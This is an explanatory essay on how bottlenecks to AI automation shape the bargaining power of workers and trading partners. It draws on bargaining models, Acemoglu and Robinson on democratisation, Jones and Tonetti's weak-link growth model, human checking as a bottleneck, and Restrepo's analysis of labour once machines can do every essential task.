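# Bottlenecks to AI automation and the bargaining power of workers and trading partners

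## How economic dependence gives workers and trading partners bargaining power

A bottleneck to AI automation is an input or permission that output cannot grow without and that nobody can quickly replace or expand. Memory chips, electricity, skilled manual work, union contracts and building permits can all be bottlenecks. Whoever controls a bottleneck may have leverage, the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Workers use leverage by striking and governments by restricting exports.

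Interest in the subject has grown with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. An employer with AGI could produce without employees, and a country with AGI could make at home much of what it now buys abroad, so both would have less reason to bargain. Bottlenecks to automation slow that change, and the people and countries that control them may be able to keep others cooperating for longer.

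### The double argument

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (PabloAMC, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that democracy and international cooperation both rest on mutual economic dependence. Rulers who need people's work have a reason to share political power with them, and states that need each other's goods have a reason to keep common rules. AGI could weaken both needs at once.

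The post contrasts "maritime" powers, which depend on trade, with "continental" ones, which try to supply themselves. It also considers how middle powers (advanced economies that, unlike the United States and China, do not build the leading AI models) might stay relevant. PabloAMC calls the whole argument "fairly speculative and likely incomplete or inaccurate". The domestic half has more support, because economists have studied for decades why elites share power at home. The claim about trade depends on one country pulling far ahead of all the others, which nobody has yet observed with AI.

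Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that people who lose their economic role inside a country still have considerable political power, whereas countries without leading AI could lose economic and political leverage together. For example, unemployed Americans can vote in American elections, unlike unemployed Filipinos.

### Why rulers share power

The best-known formal account of democratisation does not depend on the need for labour. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why Britain's rich elite gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite feared revolution, and that a promise of money would not have been enough to prevent one.

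In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor could carry out a successful revolution only in some years. In those years, the rich can give them money or the vote. The poor know that the payments will stop as soon as the danger passes, but the vote lets them set taxes even in years when they could not revolt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the elite can transfer at most 10 a year to each poor person, and that people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. With the vote, the poor collect 10 every year, which is worth 100 today. Without it, they collect 10 this year and again only in years when the threat of revolution returns. If it returns on average one year in five, the elite's promise of transfers is worth 28. A revolution that would gain each poor person 50 is worth more than that promise but less than the vote, so the elite has to concede the vote.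 If the threat returned in four years out of five, the promise would be worth 82 and the elite could keep its power by paying the transfers.

A well-organised working class may therefore end up with welfare rather than votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. They later corrected the formal proposition behind the result, so the exact threshold is less reliable than the reasoning about promises. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in *The Journal of Politics*, discusses the correction. The historical evidence is also mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* supports the general idea but notes large demonstrations that brought no obvious reform. Elites have also had things other than welfare to offer.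 University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that the British and Prussian elites used trade policy to delay democratisation.

This means that a ruler who no longer needed workers because of AGI might still have to fear them. PabloAMC's domestic argument therefore needs an extra step, which another forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, supplies. The post hypothesises that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusually many ways to make refusal damaging to the state. It gathered workers in large workplaces where they could organise, and modern states came to depend on their taxes and willingness to fight. Strikes work largely by imposing losses, so a strike that barely reduces national production obtains little. Cheap AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could also weaken the threat of revolt, though the post calls the military part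 the most speculative.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model, however, assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it. They accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder after political parties have formed. Workers in today's democracies would already have the vote when AGI arrived, which is a much better starting point than British workers had in 1832.

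Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and because they can affect who stays in power. They focus on the economic reason, which they say AGI would remove. They compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little by building schools, because it does not depend on taxing a skilled population.

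Their own evidence shows that the curse is not automatic. They cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway had strong democratic institutions before its oil wealth and put the money into a public fund worth over $300,000 a person.

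Omanis gained a great deal, but not control over how the money was spent. A later sultan could in principle spend it on something else, the same weakness that Acemoglu and Robinson found in promises of redistribution. A group can obtain a high income without gaining power over decisions. This matters for any proposal to compensate people for lost work with payments from AI profits.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern beyond the economy. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over society's main systems without any single breakthrough in AI and without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Drago and Laine would accept some of this objection, since they list regulation, high costs, sceptical managers and union pressure among the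 things that could slow automation. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that this literature underestimates the institutions that have carried liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis.

### What trading partners gain from each other

The argument about trading partners rests on comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. This can be true even if the country is worse than its partner at making everything.

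Northland and Southland are two imaginary countries. A worker in Northland needs 10 hours to build a machine and 5 hours to grow a tonne of grain. A worker in Southland needs 60 hours for the machine and 10 for the grain. Northland is faster at both, but for each machine it builds, it gives up the 2 tonnes of grain it could have grown in the same time, while Southland gives up 6 tonnes. Northland therefore has a comparative advantage in machines and Southland has one in grain.

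Suppose Northland swaps one machine for 4 tonnes of Southland's grain. Northland spends 10 hours building the machine and receives grain that would have taken it 20 hours to grow, so it saves 10 hours. Southland spends 40 hours growing the grain and receives a machine that would have taken it 60 hours to build, so it saves 20 hours. Each would lose these savings if the trade stopped, so both have a reason to keep to the rules that protect it.

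Strictly, a general productivity lead does not erode other countries' comparative advantages, though PabloAMC's summary suggests that an overwhelming one would. If AI made Northland ten times faster at producing both goods, it would still give up 2 tonnes of grain to make a machine, and it would still gain from the swap. But Northland would save only 1 hour on each machine instead of 10, while Southland would still save 20, so Southland would need the trade far more than Northland would.

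Comparative advantage disappears only when relative costs become the same for both partners. If automation sped up only Northland's grain production, until a tonne took 1 hour and 40 minutes, making a machine would mean giving up 6 tonnes of grain in both countries, and neither would gain from a swap at any price. The theory also doesn't predict how well the weaker partner lives, and this omission matters more once machines can do every essential task.

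*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. It doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop it. *AGI and war* says that trade has tended to beat conquest because people produce most of what is valuable and are hard to capture and control, a reason that would weaken if machines did the producing.

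### How a bottleneck changes the bargain

A simple bargaining model shows how a firm's dependence on its workers affects their pay. Suppose a firm and its workers can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the firm can still earn 40 by other means and the workers can earn 10. Economists call these amounts fallbacks, and the better a party's fallback is, the less it has to concede. Agreement creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If the two sides split the surplus equally, each receives its fallback plus 25, so the workers get 35 and the firm gets 65.

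Now the firm gains access to machines that could do most of the work, and its fallback rises to 80. The surplus falls to 10 and the workers get 15. Output is still 100 and everyone still has a job, but the workers have lost more than half their pay because the firm could manage without them.

With an equal split, the workers' pay is half of (joint output + workers' fallback − firm's fallback), so each one-unit increase in the firm's fallback lowers their pay by half a unit. The table adds two variations.

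| Situation | Joint output | Firm's fallback | Workers' fallback | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Machines freely available | 100 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Machines in short supply | 100 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Machines also make workers more productive | 140 | 80 | 10 | 35 | 105 |

The row with scarce machines shows the effect of a bottleneck. If the firm can buy only half the machines it wants, its fallback rises only to 60 and the workers keep 25. The workers benefit from the scarcity even if they do not own or control the machines. The last row shows that machines need not lower pay if they add as much to what the two sides produce together as to what the firm can produce alone. Even then, the workers' share of output falls from 35 per cent to 25.

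### Replaceability and the law

In *Losing Leverage* (2023), Cynthia Estlund, a professor of labour law at New York University, argues that technology is a large part of what decides the outcome. She examines the options American employers have for replacing staff, including outsourcing, moving abroad, gig work and automation. These options weaken workers even when the employer never uses them, just as the possibility of a union may lead a firm without one to raise wages. In the bargaining model, they improve the firm's fallback.

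Estlund states her claim as a hypothesis and says she lacks the tools to test it. But she cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades comes from the relative decline in pay of workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth on policy rather than technology, citing weak protection for union organising, long freezes in the federal minimum wage, and too much unemployment. Their report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, was published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group that favours stronger unions. They argue that researchers who blame technology usually begin by assuming competitive labour markets, in which wages change only when supply or demand changes.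 If employers have power over wages, a given level of employment is compatible with a wide range of pay, and law and unions help decide where in that range pay settles. They point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth sped up, yet unemployment was low and ordinary wages grew well.

Bivens and Zipperer's clearest case is trucking. Firms first put electronic recorders in long-haul lorries to check that drivers rested. Some now also use them to avoid paying drivers for time when the cargo is not moving. The same recorders could prove that a driver had spent hours queuing at a port and deserved pay for it. Bivens and Zipperer think the much stronger truckers' union of the 1950s would have rejected any attempt to impose the recorders.

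This is persuasive about monitoring, but a recorder cannot drive, so the firm depends on drivers as much as before and a union still has a large surplus to bargain over. A driverless lorry would replace the drivers and remove much of that surplus. Bargaining strength could not restore it, because it only determines who gets the surplus that remains. In the earlier example where the firm's fallback is 80, a union strong enough to win the entire surplus of 10 would bring its members' pay to 20, compared with 35 before the machines arrived.

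Law can do more when it changes the fallbacks directly. Since 1938 American employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike lawfully over pay, which almost no other advanced democracy allows. Banning this would lower the firm's fallback during a strike. Estlund favours job security rules and works councils for similar reasons, although she warns that firms might find other ways to cut costs and that strong protection for existing staff can hurt people looking for their first job. Better unemployment insurance, which the institute supports, raises the workers' fallback instead. In the model this always helps workers, but once the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal can benefit both sides and the workers live on the insurance.

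*Class of 2026*, a pair of blog posts for the institute by Elise Gould and Joe Fast (2026), found that unemployment had risen by similar amounts among young Americans with and without degrees, even though the graduates worked in occupations much more exposed to AI. Gould and Fast concluded that AI was probably not behind the weak job market. Their data ended in March 2026, and they acknowledged research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found falling employment among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. Unemployment could also have risen for different reasons in the two groups.

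Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI might be the exception. An Economic Policy Institute webinar in May 2026 considered what to do if AI did devalue labour on an unprecedented scale, and the answer in the published notes is that "ownership has to be redistributed". That would replace lost income, but it leaves open who would carry out the redistribution once workers had lost their leverage, and what would stop a later government from reversing it. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for workers to have a say in decisions while they still have some power. It recommends that employers disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and that workers sit on company boards.

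### When control of a bottleneck gives leverage

A scarce resource wins concessions only if it is hard to replace and the people who hold it can act together. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player because a revolution can deny its benefits to anyone who did not take part. They set aside the risk that each person stays home because they expect the others to. Unions exist largely to help workers act together. Exporting countries face the same problem, since each can profit by selling while the rest hold back.

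A threat to withhold something must be credible, which is difficult because carrying it out usually hurts the side that makes it. Workers on strike, for example, lose their wages. Davidson argues in *Tom Davidson's Shortform* that if the United States refused middle powers its best AI, the option of turning to China would give them leverage only if they could really take it.

Estlund notes that bargaining theorists judge power partly by how well each side can withstand delay. A firm with full warehouses can wait out a short strike, and a firm that expects robots soon can wait out a longer one or spend the time building a substitute. Suppose the firm's fallback is worth 40 a year for two years and, once the robots arrive, 80 a year for the next three. Workers who bargain each year get 35 in each of the first two years and 15 in each of the last three, or 115 in total. If both sides expect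 the robots and sign a five-year contract at the start, an equal split still gives the workers 115, or 23 a year. The contract protects them from a sudden cut, but their wages are lower in the first two years. They come out ahead overall only if the robots arrive sooner than the firm expected.

How long leverage lasts depends on the kind of bottleneck. Physical bottlenecks are shortages of things such as minerals, chips and electricity, or work that robots cannot yet do. They end when someone builds more capacity or finds another method, whether or not the party with the leverage agrees. Institutional bottlenecks are rules such as contracts, statutes and court decisions, which can bind an employer even when the machine can do the work. The American screenwriters' union, for example, has a contract that stops studios from using AI to undermine writers' claims to credit. Such rules last until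 they expire or someone with the authority to change them does. Political bottlenecks are permissions that depend on public consent, such as a local vote on a construction project. Voters are numerous and hard to organise, but they do not need to be useful to the economy to have leverage, and they get another chance to use it at the next election.

A group can sometimes use temporary bargaining power to gain lasting power. Workers whose skills are scarce this year can ask for higher pay, or for a contract clause or board seat that will outlast the scarcity. Similarly, the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model use a brief period when they threaten the elite to obtain a permanent vote.

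## Jones and Tonetti: how tasks still done by people hold back growth

Workers keep their leverage only while production needs them, so how long they keep it depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining work. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (latest version 23 November 2026), Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect this to happen slowly. They argue that making anything takes many different tasks, and that tasks with low output, which they call weak links, limit the output of the whole chain. As machines get faster at other tasks, the weak links are increasingly the ones that people still do.

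*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates this with computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Although the computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which one to invert.

### How the model combines tasks

In the model, either workers or machines can do each task, and total output is

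Y = Z × [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task completed. Z covers general improvements, such as better quality. The full version gives some tasks more weight than others.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of one task falls by 10 per cent, buyers increase their relative use of it by only about 5 per cent, so its share of their spending falls. When σ is below one, every task is essential because no amount of the others can replace it, but when σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

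In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom to about 3 per cent more recently, even though computing power had grown enormously. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower. They chose a value of 0.3.

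In an example with two tasks and σ equal to 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). A machine does the first task and a worker does one unit of the second. Each earns what an extra unit of its task adds to output.

| Situation | First task | Second task | Output | Worker's pay | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Machine ten times better | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 91% |
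| Machine improves without limit | Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Machines also do the second task | 10 | 10 (worker 1, machines 9) | 5.00 | 0.25 | 5% |

Improving the machine without limit only doubles output, because the worker still finishes just one unit of the second task. The worker's pay quadruples, although the worker is no better at the job.

The worker's gain ends once machines can do the second task as well. Output rises to 5, but the worker's unit is now one of ten, so pay drops back to 0.25. The worker's leverage falls even further than pay. When the machine was ten times better at the first task only, a strike would have stopped production completely. In the last row, a strike would reduce output from 5 to 4.74, or about 5 per cent.

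The table assumes employers compete for the worker. An employer with the kind of power over wages that Bivens and Zipperer describe could pay less than these amounts, and the worker would need leverage to get the difference.

### What happens when a machine takes over a task

Firms in the model give a task to a machine when that becomes the cheaper way to do it. If a worker earns $30 an hour and finishes 10 units, each unit costs the firm $3. A machine that rents for $60 an hour and finishes 15 units costs $4 a unit, so the firm keeps the worker. If a better machine finishes 20 units for the same rent, the two cost the same, and any further improvement leads the firm to switch.

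The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. If the machine later reaches 40 units an hour, the task costs $1.50 a unit. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only a little better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

To measure this historically, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No such record existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do. They then had it estimate how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year, machines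 took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people were still doing.

Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labour used to produce it), which grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Machines accounted for about 35 per cent of income, so their faster improvement added roughly 1.3 points to annual productivity growth (0.35 × 3.6). Everything else combined subtracted about 0.1 points.

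Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a new task after 1950. At least 87 per cent of the productivity growth would not have happened, because machines would have become extremely good at a fixed third of the work while the other two thirds limited growth. In individual industries, where the calculation starts in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 per cent in computers to 57 per cent in motor vehicles.

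The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in March they had not yet repeated it enough times to calculate a margin of error. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the guaranteed gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the growth could have come from sources other than automation. The choice of elasticity matters less, since freezing automation would still have removed 57 per cent of the growth with an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

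### From past automation to future growth

The same formula gives the benefit of making some tasks free and unlimited while nothing else changes. If those tasks now receive a share s of national income, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1 per cent if the elasticity σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also calculated the effect of unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and found that it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

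A later version of the calculation treats cognitive work as half of all inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published that version, reports a gain of 19 per cent. The formula gives this figure at an elasticity of 0.2, so a lower elasticity has offset the effect of the larger share.

These are one-time gains. To study long-run growth, Jones and Tonetti add research, which machines can also increasingly do. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and the extra output pays for more research. The effect of this loop depends on how much growth each round adds to the next. If 1 per cent more output leads, through research and automation, to less than 1 per cent more output per person, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles at a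 steady rate. If it leads to more than 1 per cent, growth in the model keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite, which is impossible in any real economy.

The March draft assumes in one scenario that machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, and in another that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
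|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Further growth from each 1% of growth | 0.95% | 2.06% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Eventual result | Very slow approach to 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

Even in the fast case, growth takes about 40 years to explode, because people remain essential to a shrinking set of tasks. In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its present trend.

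Both columns assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, in which case workers continue to receive a little over 60 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti also consider two alternatives. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, workers eventually receive all the income, as in the third row of the two-task table, and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow case, growth is practically the same in all three futures for the next 75 years, so workers in 2050 could not tell from national growth figures whether their bargaining position was about to become very strong or vanish.

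The forecasts have also changed between drafts. In Jones's slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent a year, up from just under 10 per cent in March. According to the disclosure in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his journal article, Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic from 30 June 2026, and had completed the article before the company approached him.

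### Could AI remove the weak links faster?

The slow forecast holds only if AI automates work at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that it will. He points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would concentrate their research on the bottlenecks. The two-task example shows how strong that incentive is. Improving the first task from 10 to 100 raises output only from 0.91 to 0.99, but improving the second from 1 to 10 instead raises it to 5. The scarcity that increases a worker's pay also increases the reward for automating the work. However, firms had the same incentive throughout the 20th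 century, and the historical rate of automation already reflects it, so the objection holds only if AI can be directed at bottlenecks more effectively than earlier machines could.

He also questions whether research will stay as hard as it has been. Jones and Tonetti assume that each discovery makes the next considerably harder to find, and they set the parameter that measures this to −2. AI could raise the value by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work. If it rose to −1, each 1 per cent of growth in the slow case would lead to about 1.4 per cent of further growth, up from 0.95 per cent. Growth would then eventually explode even in this case, which had looked like business as usual.

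Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to Jones and Tonetti's model, meaning AI systems whose number can grow as fast as companies invest in them. Jones and Tonetti could reply that the machines in their model already are digital workers, since a machine fully replaces a worker at any task it takes over. The disagreement would then be about how many new tasks such systems can take over each year. Coey accepts that proposing changes is much easier than building a better model.

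Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, whereas the slow forecast implies the 2040s or later. He expects the weak links after that to be mostly things such as energy. Machines may never take over some human work, such as caring for people with dementia, but he doubts that companies would need that work to expand.

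A weak link can slow the economy without giving workers leverage. If electricity limits output, whoever controls the electricity has the leverage. And although every task in the formula is essential to total output, a company building data centres can withstand a strike by kindergarten teachers for much longer than one by electricians.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek present a more formal challenge in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (April 2026). They model an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up research in others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in their model can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough. The same is true of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, so the two papers differ less on whether an explosion is possible than on how fast AI will advance. *A New Theory of Value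 for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the conditions for an explosion "demanding".

Research also has weak links. AI researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that a shortage of either could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on research progress as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

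If AI doubled the pace of automation across the whole economy, the effect on growth would be large. By an approximation in the March draft, the loop becomes self-sustaining once machines take over about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate is 1.7 per cent, so doubling it to 3.4 would far exceed that threshold. But rapid progress in AI models would not automatically double the rate. Firms automate a task when they find it cheaper to use a machine, and that depends on equipment, customers, law and the other tasks in the job as well as on the AI model.

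Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think it is more reasonable to expect 4 to 5 per cent, which is well above Jones and Tonetti's slow case and about where their fast case begins.

So far, productivity statistics show little sign of faster growth. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. A Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder grew only 0.2 per cent over the year. Those figures predate the AI models of 2026, and forecasts of slow growth and of eventually explosive growth both predict slow growth today.

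### Human checking as the last bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu suggest in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) that checking work could outlast other human tasks. They argue that AI will make work cheap to carry out, and that growth will then depend on how much of it people can check. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience.

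Suppose an analyst can write 4 reports a day or check 20. If AI writes the reports, the analyst can approve 20 a day, five times as many as before. A better AI that writes 1,000 reports a day adds nothing, because the analyst can still check only 20. Checking has become the weak link, so the analyst should be able to command higher pay. Catalini and colleagues expect income to shift towards people who can verify work or accept legal responsibility for it. They think the need for checking also explains why AI first became popular for chat, images and short code, which a person can judge in seconds.

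Human checking is an unusual bottleneck, however, because a firm can skip it. Suppose checking a report costs $50, and 1 unchecked report in 100 contains a mistake that costs the firm $2,000 and its customers $8,000. Unchecked mistakes cost the firm an average of $20 a report, so it saves money by skipping the check. Including customers' losses, the average is $100, which is more than the check costs. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will have growing reason to release unchecked work as AI gets cheaper. In this example, the firm would pay for the check if the law made it cover all the damage. The checker's bargaining power therefore depends partly on liability rules, so this bottleneck is as much institutional as physical.

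Firms could also use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues object that two systems with similar blind spots will miss the same mistakes and create false confidence. They expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training the experts it will need later. Meanwhile, existing experts earn income by turning what they know into training data, which reduces their bargaining power later.

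Their argument is theoretical, and they do not show that checking will always be harder to automate than the work itself. Computers already test software and verify mathematical proofs. It is more plausible that human checking will be a bottleneck where the answer takes years to become clear or where people disagree about what counts as good work.

### Which tasks still need people

A job usually contains several tasks, so automating most of them can make the person who does the rest more valuable. Jones uses radiologists as his example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car could do their whole job.

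The model is less useful for understanding what happens to people who lose their jobs, because it assumes that workers who lose one task move immediately to another and earn the same wage as everyone else. Employment data suggest that adjusting is harder for people starting their careers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of the research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that Gould and Fast had acknowledged. With more data, the researchers found no widespread job losses, but the employment gap associated with AI had widened to 19 per cent for young workers.

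Young people who are never hired have little way to resist. They cannot strike against a firm they don't work for, and its existing staff may not notice any threat. The position of existing staff may even improve for a time. If firms train fewer juniors, experienced people who can choose the right question and recognise a bad answer become scarcer, so their employers have more reason to keep them.

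## Restrepo: what labour is worth when machines can do every essential task

Jones and Tonetti mostly study the long period in which people still do some essential tasks. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what happens once machines can do all of them. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that people could still find paid work but that economic growth would no longer depend on them.

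### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo's first premise is that AGI exists, so a finite amount of compute could replace a person in any kind of work. "Compute" includes the energy and machinery that computers need for physical jobs. He argues that even in therapy, enough compute could make up for the human touch that software may lack, for example by running a system that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. Such a system might cost too much to be practical, in which case the therapist would keep the job.

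The second premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose from 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10²¹ recently, and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Local opposition to data centres or shortages could slow this growth, but he sets these aside.

He then divides work according to whether the economy could keep growing without more of it. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for output to keep growing, or else it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, delivering goods and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. Restrepo suggests this category includes crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and possibly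 his own profession.

The term "bottleneck work" can mislead. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin report that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper took the term to mean small steps that AI could not do by itself, such as supplying a bank account number. In Restrepo's sense, producing energy would still be bottleneck work after machines took it over, but energy workers would no longer control a bottleneck.

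### From multiplying to adding

If people built all the houses and machines did everything else, the economy would have more and more of everything except houses as compute grew. Eventually an extra house would be valuable enough to justify moving some compute into building. The same reasoning applies to all bottleneck work, so machines end up doing every kind, though people may work alongside them, and only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

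From then on, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. Suppose a country's workforce could either sort parcels, which would otherwise take 2 units of compute, or care for patients, which would take 10. The workforce contributes most by caring for patients, because this frees 10 units of compute for other uses. If each unit of compute produces one unit of output, then total output is

Y = Q + 10,

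where Q is the amount of compute. Restrepo's full formula adds up the contributions of workers with different skills, valuing each at the most compute-hungry work that person can do. In a competitive market, labour earns the 10 that it adds.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Labour's income | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
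| 990 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row, but a general strike that once halved output now reduces it by 1 per cent. The owners of compute lose nothing. In the last row they earn 990 whether or not anyone works, because the 10 lost from output is what they would have paid in wages. A union of all workers could never win more than 10 by threatening to strike, however rich the owners became.

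Before AGI, compute and labour are more like numbers multiplied together. Suppose output is √(Q × L), where L is labour, and Q and L are both 20. Output is then 20 and labour earns half of it, as in the table's first row, but a general strike would stop all production. The labour share is therefore a poor measure of leverage, because workers could lose much of their power to disrupt the economy while still receiving half of its income.

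Restrepo notes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped. With AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed."

Output in this economy grows as fast as compute, or faster if machines also do all scientific research. For example, if compute grows by 20 per cent a year and the parameter for how quickly new ideas become harder to find is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. Growth does not explode as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, because Restrepo assumes that higher output does not speed up the growth of compute.

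### How soon labour's share would shrink

Labour's share of income approaches zero only as compute grows far beyond today's level, which may take a long time. Restrepo puts the work of one human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, ten billion people add up to 10²⁸, which is negligible beside 10⁵⁴. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that the world had only about 10²² operations a second of AI compute in 2025. That capacity would have to double between 10 and 20 times to match the brains of everyone now alive. If it doubled every year, labour could still receive half of all income one or two decades from now, even if AGI arrived tomorrow. This calculation is very rough, since replacing a worker may take much more or much less compute than a brain uses.

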